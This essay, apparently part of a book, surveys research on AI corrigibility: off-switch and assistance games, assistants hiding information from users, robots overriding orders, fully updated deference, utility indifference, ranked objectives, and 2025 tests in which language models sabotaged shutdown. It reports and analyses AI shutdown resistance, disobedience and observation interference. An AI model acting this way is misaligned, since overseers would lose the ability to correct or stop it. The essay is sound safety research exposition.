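If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, agreeing is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

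The assistant does better if it runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code. She gives the same answers as before, but they now also gain 3 when her computer runs version 1.0 and the code suits it. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational, because she benefits more on average that way.

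The original theorem still holds as a special case. If the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, the robot can always wait without loss, even if neither of them knows everything about the situation. The robot never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

Garber and colleagues show that a robot can defer less when its owner knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the owner can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole version number, it runs one of two types of code without asking. Her extra knowledge leads her to approve on 1.1 and refuse on 1.0, which is right for one type of code and wrong for the other. The average payoff still rises, from 1 to 4/3. In another example, an assistant that can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" also defers less, so keeping a robot ignorant does not reliably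 make it defer more.

### Why a little communication can reduce deference

The obvious solution is to let the robot tell its owner what it knows. Extra messages can never lower the best payoff the two can achieve, because they can ignore the messages. If the robot can report everything it sees, the owner has all the information, and the robot can always leave the decision to her.

A robot that can report only part of what it sees may defer less than one that can report nothing. Garber and colleagues prove this with an abstract game. With the payoffs they print, a robot that always defers does as well as one that defers less, but a small change to the payoffs removes the tie.

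The same structure can arise with a household robot that plans to clean a stained chair. Only the robot can see which cleaner is in the bottle, and only the owner knows what covers the chair. All twelve combinations of cleaner and covering are equally likely, and leaving the stain is worth 0.

| Chair | Wool cleaner | Silk cleaner | Mild soap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Silk | −10 | 5 | −2 |
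| Leather | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Cotton | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot can only ask whether to go ahead, its best policy is always to ask. The person agrees only if the chair is cotton, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.

If the robot now has a light that shines red or green when it asks, its best plan is to use red for the wool cleaner and green for the silk cleaner, and to use the soap without asking. She can then approve the wool cleaner on wool, the silk cleaner on silk, and either one on cotton. The average rises to 39/12 = 3.25. If the robot also asked about the soap, the soap would have to share a colour with one of the cleaners, and the average would be slightly lower, at 38/12. With a third colour, the robot would go back to always asking, and the average would be 43/12, or about 3.58.

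If the payoffs include everything the owner cares about, she is better off with the robot that uses the soap unasked. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture all of a person's preferences, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it could do harm. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

The best policies in these games can require the owner to infer something from the fact that the robot asked her. Experiments suggest that people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two ahead, so Garber and colleagues also studied an owner who draws no such inference. With this owner, the deletion assistant still does best by running the old code without asking. But the payoff can fall when she has better information herself, so the robot may have a reason to keep her less informed.

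### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied this problem in games that can last many steps. An assistant interferes with a person's observations if it could have given her more information by another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They found that even an assistant that fully shares her goals may have reasons to interfere.

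Suppose she wants to install one of ten versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list she sees. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work.

The assistant no longer has a reason to hide the versions if it can tell her which ones work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions. The same is true if it knows nothing that she doesn't. They doubt that the first result settles the matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

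They also prove that interference is never necessary for the best payoff when it is judged by the assistant's whole policy. For example, if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. But this requires her to know the policy, because otherwise she just gets a list with versions missing.

An assistant may also hide information to find out what a person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand of ordinary processor. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, sees which she picks, and uses the answer when it later chooses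 for her.

This reason disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions. It would also disappear if she used her choice between the two ordinary machines as a code for her views on graphics processors, but hardly anyone would think of that. The obvious alternative is to ask her. Emmons and colleagues reply that frequent questions would be a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make, but that is a weak justification for faking a choice when one question about graphics processors would be enough.

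Even with better communication, the assistant still has a reason to hide information from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. She is noisily rational and picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in value she expects.

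After reading the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, so the average payoff is about 3.93. After reading the manual, she is almost always right when the difference is 7 but right only 73% of the time when it is 1, so the average is about 3.86. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. The advantage is tiny because the extra mistakes she makes with the manual happen when a wrong choice loses little.

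Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that only she could see and another that the assistant could sometimes see. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it knew less about them than she did. When she was more rational, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. If the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid lowered the average payoff.

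Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. They suggest that designers could make assistants disclose when they are hiding something and let users override them. These safeguards matter because a user who finds something missing cannot easily tell whether the assistant hid it for her benefit or for another reason.

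### When the robot's own assumptions are wrong

So far, the robot has been right about its owner and what she might want. But an error in its built-in assumptions, called misspecification, can remove all its reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an example where a programmer makes one sign error.

His numbers can be applied to the papers on the study floor. Let θ be 1 if the owner needs the papers and 0 if they are rubbish, with equal probability. Throwing them out is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if they are rubbish and −50 if she needs them. Stacking them neatly is worth 1 either way. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has mistakenly written 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

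With the correct formula, the robot throws the papers out or stacks them as she tells it to. The result is worth 2 or 1, or 1.5 on average. With the wrong formula, throwing them out seems to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the 1 from stacking, so the robot throws them out whatever she says. The true average is then (2 − 50)/2 = −24. If the robot has a 10% chance of having the wrong formula, the expected value of using it is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05.

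An off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot uses Bayes's rule, but it interprets her orders with the wrong formula. The formula implies that throwing the papers out is best whether or not she needs them, so the robot treats an order to stop as a mistake she is equally likely to make in either case. It therefore learns nothing about θ from the order, and it does not consider that the formula might be wrong.

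The basic theorem does not cover this robot because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about her reward are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If the robot initially assigns zero probability to her needing the papers, Bayes's rule will keep that probability at zero no matter how many times she protests.

The robot can also be wrong about how the person chooses her actions. For example, Lazarski and Fisac's literal robot built the wrong Tetris shape because it assumed she was acting alone. The same problem can arise whenever every action that is best for her goal is also best for some other goal.

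### When disobedience helps, and when it does harm

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculated what would be lost if robots simply did as they were told, as Carey's example might suggest they should. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. An obedient robot can never do better than her orders, but a robot that infers what she wants from all her past orders can sometimes correct a mistaken one.

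Suppose a coffee robot is 95% sure that its owner prefers decaf at night and knows that she presses the wrong button 10% of the time. One night she orders regular coffee. By Bayes's rule, the probability that she prefers regular coffee rises to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32%. If both mistakes would be equally bad, the robot should bring her decaf.

Milli and colleagues consider a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. They prove that, with a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average at every step as one that always obeys. If she is perfectly rational, the best policy is always to obey. Otherwise, the robot does strictly better than an obedient one at some point. As it learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying,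 but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

If the person ordered ordinary coffee because she has to work all night, and the coffee robot's model can't represent that reason, the robot will treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues represented what a person may care about as a list of features, each with a weight that the robot has to learn. They compared robots whose lists left out relevant features with robots whose lists included irrelevant ones.

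A robot may be unable to follow some orders if its list of what its owner cares about is too short. Suppose the study robot assumes that its owner cares only about how much of the floor is clean. Cleaning the whole floor is best if the weight on cleanliness is positive, and cleaning none of it is best if the weight is negative, so no weight makes half the floor the best amount to clean. When she tells the robot to clean only half, it treats the order as a mistake and cleans either everything or nothing.

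She gave the order because her papers are lying on the other half. If the robot's list also included undisturbed papers, her order would make sense. Cleaning half would score 0.5 for cleanliness and 1 for undisturbed papers, while cleaning everything would score 1 and 0. Cleaning half would be the best choice whenever undisturbed papers mattered more than half as much as cleanliness, and the robot could learn from her order that they did.

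In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right list of features. They still did better than an obedient robot and eventually gained as much as a robot with the right list.

### What the repairs cost

Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is sensible, but a designer can add only the features she has thought of. Carey adds that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, and any bug in these could bring back the original problem.

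Milli and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to estimate the person's preferences, which is to ignore the prior and pick the weights that make her past orders most probable. If she is noisily rational and the robot overestimates how often she errs, all the estimated weights grow by the same factor, so its choice of action doesn't change. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection, because the same error makes it rely too much on its prior. On her first order, a robot using the simpler method is also at least as obedient as any other robot that infers her preferences. But it gives up some of the value it could have gained from a good prior.

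The robot can use that early obedience to check its own model. During a trial period, it obeys every order and works out what it would have done if each had been the first it received. If its model had the right features, it would nearly always have done as the person said. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not worsen the others' results after the trial. During the trial, however, the robot follows even the person's mistaken orders.

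Carey found an error that the test would miss. Suppose a robot's software treats "shut down" and "go into standby" as the same action, and always carries out that action by going into standby. The robot passes the trial because its model predicts the person's orders perfectly, but afterwards it goes into standby every time the person tells it to shut down.

A designer could instead program the robot to obey the off switch whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the owner tells the robot to stack the papers and switches it off if it starts to throw them out. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, so the expected value is 0.9 instead of −1.05. But if the faulty robot can throw the papers out somewhere she cannot reach the switch, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

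Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down removes its reason to avoid the switch, but then even a correct robot tries to get itself switched off and does no work. Carey also considers a reward exactly equal to what the robot would expect from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch has even a small drawback, but fails if it has a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

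Imperfect deference may be a more realistic goal. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found that repeating the game, human error and burdensome feedback can each stop a robot from deferring. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a robot that nearly always accepts correction might still avoid the worst disasters.

Carey preferred a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even when the rest of the software was badly wrong. The robot must have no reason to remove or ignore the module and some small reason to keep it. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims to prove that a robot is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game if it ranks deference and access to the switch strictly above its task. But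 if the file-deletion assistant always had to ask, its average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1, and its owner would lose that value even when the assistant's model of her was correct.

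## Will a machine still defer once it has learned all it can?

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let her stop it, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. But each decision leaves it with less to learn. After ten years in the same house, it may know her preferences so well that it no longer expects anything she says to change its mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a robot will stop deferring to her, and that a clever enough robot will stop much earlier because it can foresee this. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

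### Why a machine would rather learn than shut down

The argument originally appeared in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a reference website. The page describes an AI with three theories about its true goal, which it considers equally likely. The AI also believes that people know which theory is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example in which people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50% each.

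Suppose the AI could create 100 units of value by making only the right item and none by making the wrong one. Picking one at random, or making half of each, is worth 50 on average. If the AI shuts down, people will make the right item themselves, less efficiently, for a value of 60, so it should shut down. The AI can consider people much less competent than itself and still leave the job to them, because they know which item to make.

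Arbital then points out that the AI can instead avoid the shutdown, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and make whichever they want. If finding out uses up 5 units, this option is worth 95. People's only advantage over the AI was knowing what they wanted, and the AI can learn that by watching or asking them.

The AI can resist before it has finished learning. It is still undecided between the two theories when it compares 95 with 60, so it already has a reason to protect itself. The basic off-switch theorem does not cover this case, because the robot in that game must act, wait for the human to decide, or switch itself off, and cannot postpone its choice until it knows more.

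If one of the AI's theories is right, people should be glad that it resisted, because they get 95 instead of 60. The danger is that all of its theories are wrong. In Alexander's version, the AI never doubts that it should make paperclips, but it is unsure what colour they should be. It asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everybody and fills the universe with red paperclips.

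Arbital explains why an AI would not keep deferring if designers made it uncertain for ever by having it believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the true goal. The AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people to do what the true goal required, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks nothing could ever resolve its uncertainty, it will behave like a machine with a fixed objective, which has no reason to accept shutdown.

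### How a faulty update rule makes a robot disobedient

Suppose a household robot must decide whether its owner's old letters are rubbish. She treasures them, but the robot at first thinks there is a 50% chance that they are rubbish. It then watches what she does with old electricity bills. Its model doesn't distinguish bills from letters. Under its model, she would throw out a given sheet 80% of the time if old paper was rubbish to her, and 40% of the time if she wanted to keep it. Each bill she throws out therefore doubles the robot's odds that the letters are rubbish.

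The robot also assumes that she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, so an order to stop divides the odds by nine. After one bill the odds are 2 to 1, and an order to stop lowers them to 2 to 9, so the robot leaves the letters alone. After five bills the odds are 32 to 1, and an order to stop still leaves them above 3 to 1, so the robot throws the letters out if both mistakes would be equally bad. After twenty bills she would have to tell the robot to stop seven times before it stopped, even if it treated each order as fresh evidence.

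If the robot had the right rule, it would have learned nothing about the letters from the bills and would still obey her. A robot with the wrong rule becomes less obedient as it gathers evidence, because it overrules her once it estimates it is less likely to be mistaken than she is. An owner who tested it in its first week would not detect the problem.

### Does a learning rule solve the problem or restate it?

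Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection to the whole idea of learning the goal. Russell wants machines to learn what people want because nobody can write it down correctly. But somebody then has to write the rule the machine uses to learn it. A rule that is sure to converge on the right goal would amount to specifying that goal, so Ngo thinks asking for one only restates the original problem.

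Russell answered an objection of this kind in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. If somebody asked you for the square root of a trillion-digit number, you could not work it out in your head, but you could write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Russell says that if this merely moves the problem up a level, computer science has never made any progress.

Yudkowsky concedes that a rule able to learn all of human preference is almost certainly much simpler than human preference itself, and that looking for one is progress. But he thinks such a rule would not make the off switch useful, because people will not need the switch if the rule is perfect, and the machine will not let them use it if the rule is faulty. In his view, the machine will also resist correction of the rule, just as a machine with a fixed objective resists a change to that objective.

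Russell's comparison is a good answer to Ngo but a weaker one to Yudkowsky. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but the nearest thing to a check on whether a machine has learned what people want is their reactions to what it does, and a fully updated machine no longer gives those reactions much weight.

### Russell's defence of the broad prior

Russell also complains that his critics misunderstand his proposal. Their example works, he says, only if designers make the AI certain from the start that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and unsure only about the colour. He would start with a weak prior that narrows gradually as evidence comes in. As long as the AI can still learn something, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

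He also responds to the possibility that the AI would stay on in order to learn. If it would only keep watching people, and this is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. If watching might do harm, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI cannot be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to let them decide.

Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops exploring when further evidence would be worth less than the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on the average of its remaining beliefs, which may still be far from what people want. On this account, that action can be harmful even if the machine's earlier watching was harmless.

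A broad prior works well for the paperclip example but does not help in the letters example, where the robot initially gave the truth a 50% probability but came to reject it by misreading the evidence. Designers therefore need both a prior that includes the truth and an accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

Russell adds that small errors may not matter much. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, so that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still do far better than they would alone. That follows if the 0.1% refers to the value lost. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a nearly right objective, missing only one attribute, can still lead to an unlimited loss. Alexander doesn't take a side. He thinks the two men's underlying disagreement is about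 whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing would correct.

### When a machine would be right to refuse

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who compared assistance with reward learning in 2020, replies instead that a well-aligned agent may rightly refuse some shutdowns. A robot carrying a child out of a burning house should not stop because somebody in the street has pressed a shutdown button. If a machine knows what people want, an order that would prevent it is a mistake, and they would not want the machine to obey. Some defenders of assistance games go further and say that the critics are asking for something impossible, a rational machine that never concludes that its owner is confused.

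But a machine that has learned the wrong goal will refuse just as confidently as one that has learned the right goal. Suppose the learning rule has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty machine will do 1,000 units of damage unless its owner can stop it. If the rule is sound, the owner will wrongly stop the machine 10% of the time and lose 1 unit each time. Always obeying her has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. Letting the machine decide has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Its designers should therefore make it obey, even though it would be right to refuse nearly every time she tried to stop it by mistake.

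Designers cannot rely on the machine to decide whether it should still defer, because a faulty machine would use its faulty rule to estimate the chance that it was faulty. The designers have to make that decision before they switch it on.

A more modest defence of assistance games treats them as a definition of the problem. They specify exactly what a helpful machine should do, but leave open where the prior and the model of the human come from. They might also serve as a stopgap. A new machine has a lot to learn and so defers, which gives its designers time to find their mistakes.

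Arbital's point about foresight limits how long a stopgap can last, but a machine also needs some prospect of success before resistance is worthwhile. In the paperclip example, shutting down was worth 60 and resisting successfully was worth 95. Suppose that after a failed attempt, people switch the AI off anyway and the disruption leaves a value of only 50. If r is the chance of success, the AI resists when

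95r + 50(1 − r) > 60

or when r is more than about 22%. A weak machine will therefore defer for longer than a strong one with the same beliefs.

### What a corrigible machine would have to do

Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have treated correction as a problem of its own. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list error-tolerant designs as a separate topic from specifying values. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for a corrigible agent, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates:

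1. It shuts down when people ask it to.
2. It does not stop them from pressing the shutdown button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anybody else to.
4. Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its goal in the normal way.

A machine could meet all five and still do harm, for example while its owner was asleep. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) therefore includes the person in the definition. Its main concept, shutdown instructability, has three conditions. The AI must obey a command to shut down. The person must be vigilant, giving the command whenever she would expect to be better off with the AI stopped. And shutting down must be cautious, meaning an immediate shutdown would have an expected value of at least zero for her.

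Together, these conditions guarantee that the AI does not leave her worse off on average. She lets it continue only when she expects this to be at least as good as stopping it, and stopping it is worth at least zero. But the guarantee depends on her as well as on the AI, and she will find it hard to be vigilant if the AI's plans are too complicated for her to judge. Caution also fails if stopping the AI would do harm, for example when it is halfway through landing an aeroplane.

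Carey and Everitt also define an alternative, shutdown alignment, which requires less human oversight but protects people's autonomy less well. They acknowledge that caution and vigilance both depend on what the person truly values. Their algorithm for ensuring shutdown instructability works only if the agent understands both concepts, so the agent still needs to learn something about her values.

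### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 work. It compensates the machine for shutdown. Let N be the utility the machine expects if nobody presses the button, S the utility it expects from shutting down, and p the probability that somebody presses. Without compensation, its expected utility is (1 − p)N + pS, so if N is greater than S it will try to make p smaller. If the designers add N − S whenever somebody presses the button, the sum becomes

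(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

Since p has dropped out, the machine gains nothing by preventing a press or by provoking one. This holds no matter how much it has learned about its owner.

Unfortunately, p also drops out of the machine's plans. Suppose a robot has left the milk on the counter, and there is a 90% chance that its owner will switch it off for the afternoon. Putting the milk away now would take 0.1 units of time, which the robot could save by waiting until its next trip to the fridge. It leaves the milk out because it plans as though nobody will press the button.

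An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button working, so even a small benefit is enough to make it dismantle the button, as Carey found. *Core Safety Values* adds that indifference does not make the machine honest or ensure that the agents it builds will obey. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that gives the machine an incentive to protect the layer's main parts. He proved in a mathematical model that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

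### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that ordinary preferences make the shutdown problem very hard. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises his result. A machine will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed. A machine that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

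Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness, the assumption that for any two options a machine either prefers one or counts them as equal. His machine has preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. A coffee robot would prefer making six cups in an hour to making five, but it would have no preference between six cups in one hour and twelve in three. It doesn't count these as equal either. If it did, adding a cup to either option would make it prefer that option, but it still has no preference.

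Tampering with the button changes how long the robot runs and uses time it could have spent making coffee. Whenever the shutdown came, the robot would have made fewer cups by tampering than it could have by leaving the button alone, so it does not tamper, even if it has no uncertainty about anything.

The same reasoning means that the robot will not spend effort keeping the cat off the button. Incomplete preferences can also lead a robot into bad exchanges. If it plans to make six cups in one hour, it might switch to twelve cups in three hours, and then to five cups in one hour, because it had no preference either time. The final plan is worse than the first. The robot can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has given up, but its designers must make sure that it does. They would also have to stop it from filling in the missing preferences later, as Omohundro might expect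 a self-improving machine to do.

### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the trouble comes from using a single reward. Nayebi considers machines that can switch themselves off or rewire themselves to receive more than twice the normal maximum reward. Their reward function gives positive scores to some states that people regard as catastrophic. He claims to prove that no single reward function meets all five of Soares's requirements across such cases.

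He replaces it with five scores. From the most important to the least, they are for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In the one-step version, the robot gets +1 for waiting for its owner and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off. By not waiting, it therefore loses 2 points for deference. At most, it could gain 2 points for truthfulness, 1 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2B for the task, where B is the largest value the task can have in either direction. If α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on deference, truthfulness, irreversibility and the task, the robot always waits if

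α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

The belief about what she wants does not appear in this condition, so learning more about her cannot weaken the robot's deference.

Designers would probably have to train a machine to estimate these scores, and its estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves a limit on how often such a machine fails in the one-step game. For example, if deference, truthfulness and caution each win by a margin of 10 points, the planning is perfect and the estimated total is never off by more than 0.05, the probability of failure is at most 6%. The last condition is demanding, since trained systems are usually least accurate in situations unlike their training.

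The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the scores. Nayebi shows that if an attacker can change the machine however they like, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever disobey. A procedure can still check whether it disobeys within a fixed number of steps.

### Ranking shutdown above an assistance game

Designers can combine ranked objectives with assistance games. Benavoli and colleagues do this by ranking a shutdown rule above the owner's preferences about the task. If the owner has told the robot to shut down, shutting down scores 1 and staying on scores 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed. The robot compares its options by this score first and considers her task preferences only if the options tie. It learns those preferences from her choices and may be uncertain about them.

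Once such a robot knows her tastes perfectly, it may well stop asking her what to cook, but it will still shut down when she tells it to. Under this design, Yudkowsky's argument applies to the robot's task but not to its shutdown.

Enough tasks could outweigh even a large bonus for obedience. If obeying is worth 100, a robot that could finish eleven tasks worth 10 each by staying on would disobey. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot would no longer prefer a good meal to a bad one. Ranking obedience strictly above tasks avoids both problems. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater.

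Designers have to write the shutdown rule themselves. If the robot had to learn it from records of the owner's choices that didn't show whether she had ordered a shutdown, it would learn only which outcome she had chosen more often. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that she makes mistakes about the task but not about shutdown. They argue that other arrangements can make a shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. A vaguer rule would be much harder to rank above all others. A robot that put "do not kill" first, for example, might refuse to drive out for coffee because every drive risks a fatal accident.

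Telling a machine about the ranking does not give it ranked objectives. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence over the user's instructions.

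Their paper also calls for incomplete preferences, but in the human, whereas Thornley proposes them for the machine. Suppose an owner cares about clean floors and about quiet but has no fixed way to trade one for the other. If the robot makes her choose between vacuuming and sweeping, she may say vacuuming on Monday and sweeping on Tuesday. The robot will infer that she makes mistakes, and once it has no uncertainty left, it will not consult her. If she can answer that she cannot rank the two options, a perfectly rational owner no longer looks irrational, and asking her is never worse than deciding for her. Companies that train language models on human comparisons usually do not offer this answer. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their ranking into a real system.

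### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and drops the uncertainty about preferences. At each step, an already trained AI system proposes an action. A second agent, added as a control layer, chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same moment, a human chooses either to trust the system or to oversee it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. If the agent plays, she cannot intervene.

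The two players share a reward, as in an assistance game, but here the designers write it. They include a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing, which in one simulation were 50 and 0.1 each. For a single step considered alone, asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2, so oversight is worthwhile if the probability that it prevents an unsafe action is more than 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

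Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting on its own instead of asking the human, the human does not lose. This is obvious when the agent and the human have the same reward. The theorem also covers some cases where their interests differ, provided that one shared quantity tracks how each player's own choices affect that player, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

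In the simulation, the original system had learned to cross a grid before the experimenters added lava to its route. The overseer could recognise lava but did not know where the system was going, so she replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The players learned to avoid the lava completely, and each intervened on about 28% of steps.

The second test used tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user's instructions were ambiguous. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. A language model also played the human, so the test does not measure how often a busy person would check.

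The agent kept asking after it had learned which steps were risky, because asking was its only way to replace a dangerous action. If it could choose a safe action itself, it would have no reason to incur the penalty for asking. To keep it asking, the designers would have to withhold that option or give it another reason to ask.

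## Can a machine work out what people want from what they do?

The robot that watched its owner throw out electricity bills drew the wrong conclusion about her letters because it had the wrong rule for interpreting her actions. Every robot in an assistance game needs such a rule, which describes how a person's actions depend on her preferences. Nobody can observe her preferences directly, so the designer has to assume something about this link before the robot can learn from her.

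### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Early inverse reinforcement learning looked for a single reward function that explained a person's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead calculated how probable each candidate was. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability P(R) that the robot gives to each reward function R before it has watched anybody. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that somebody with reward function R would take action a in state s:

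P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α × Q*(s, a, R))

Q* is the total reward the human can expect if she takes the action and then acts as well as possible, and α is the robot's confidence in her ability to choose well. This model again treats her as noisily rational. To get the posterior, its new belief about R, the robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each action she took and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

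Suppose a robot does its owner's shopping and wants to know whether she prefers biscuits or apples after dinner. It considers two reward functions, which it thinks equally likely. In one, a biscuit is worth 1 more to her than an apple, and in the other an apple is worth 1 more. With α = 1, somebody who prefers biscuits takes one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and somebody who prefers apples takes one 27% of the time. If she takes a biscuit, the probability that she prefers biscuits rises to

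(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further biscuit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. After five evenings of biscuits the odds are 148 to 1, and the robot is more than 99% sure. With α = 3, a single biscuit would have made it 95% sure.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to get as much reward as she can, not experimenting, and that her habits don't change. Under these assumptions, each evening is a separate piece of evidence, so the robot can multiply the odds like this.

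Real tasks have far too many possible reward functions to check one by one, and finding Q* for even one means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used a random walk through the reward functions that visits the more probable ones more often. They tested it on simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some of the agents had not quite learned the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method estimated their rewards much more accurately than an earlier algorithm.

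They also proved, as Russell accepts, that a robot that can learn nothing more should optimise the average of the possible reward functions. That average depends on the prior, through which the designer can add her own knowledge. For treasure-hunting adventure games, they designed a prior that gives similar situations similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

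### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Russell published in 2000, describes all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. These always include a constant function, which assigns the same reward to everything. If biscuits, apples and everything else are worth 0 to a person, all her choices give the same total, so any choice is optimal. Ng and Russell got round this by choosing the reward function that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the behaviour alone can't confirm that it is right.

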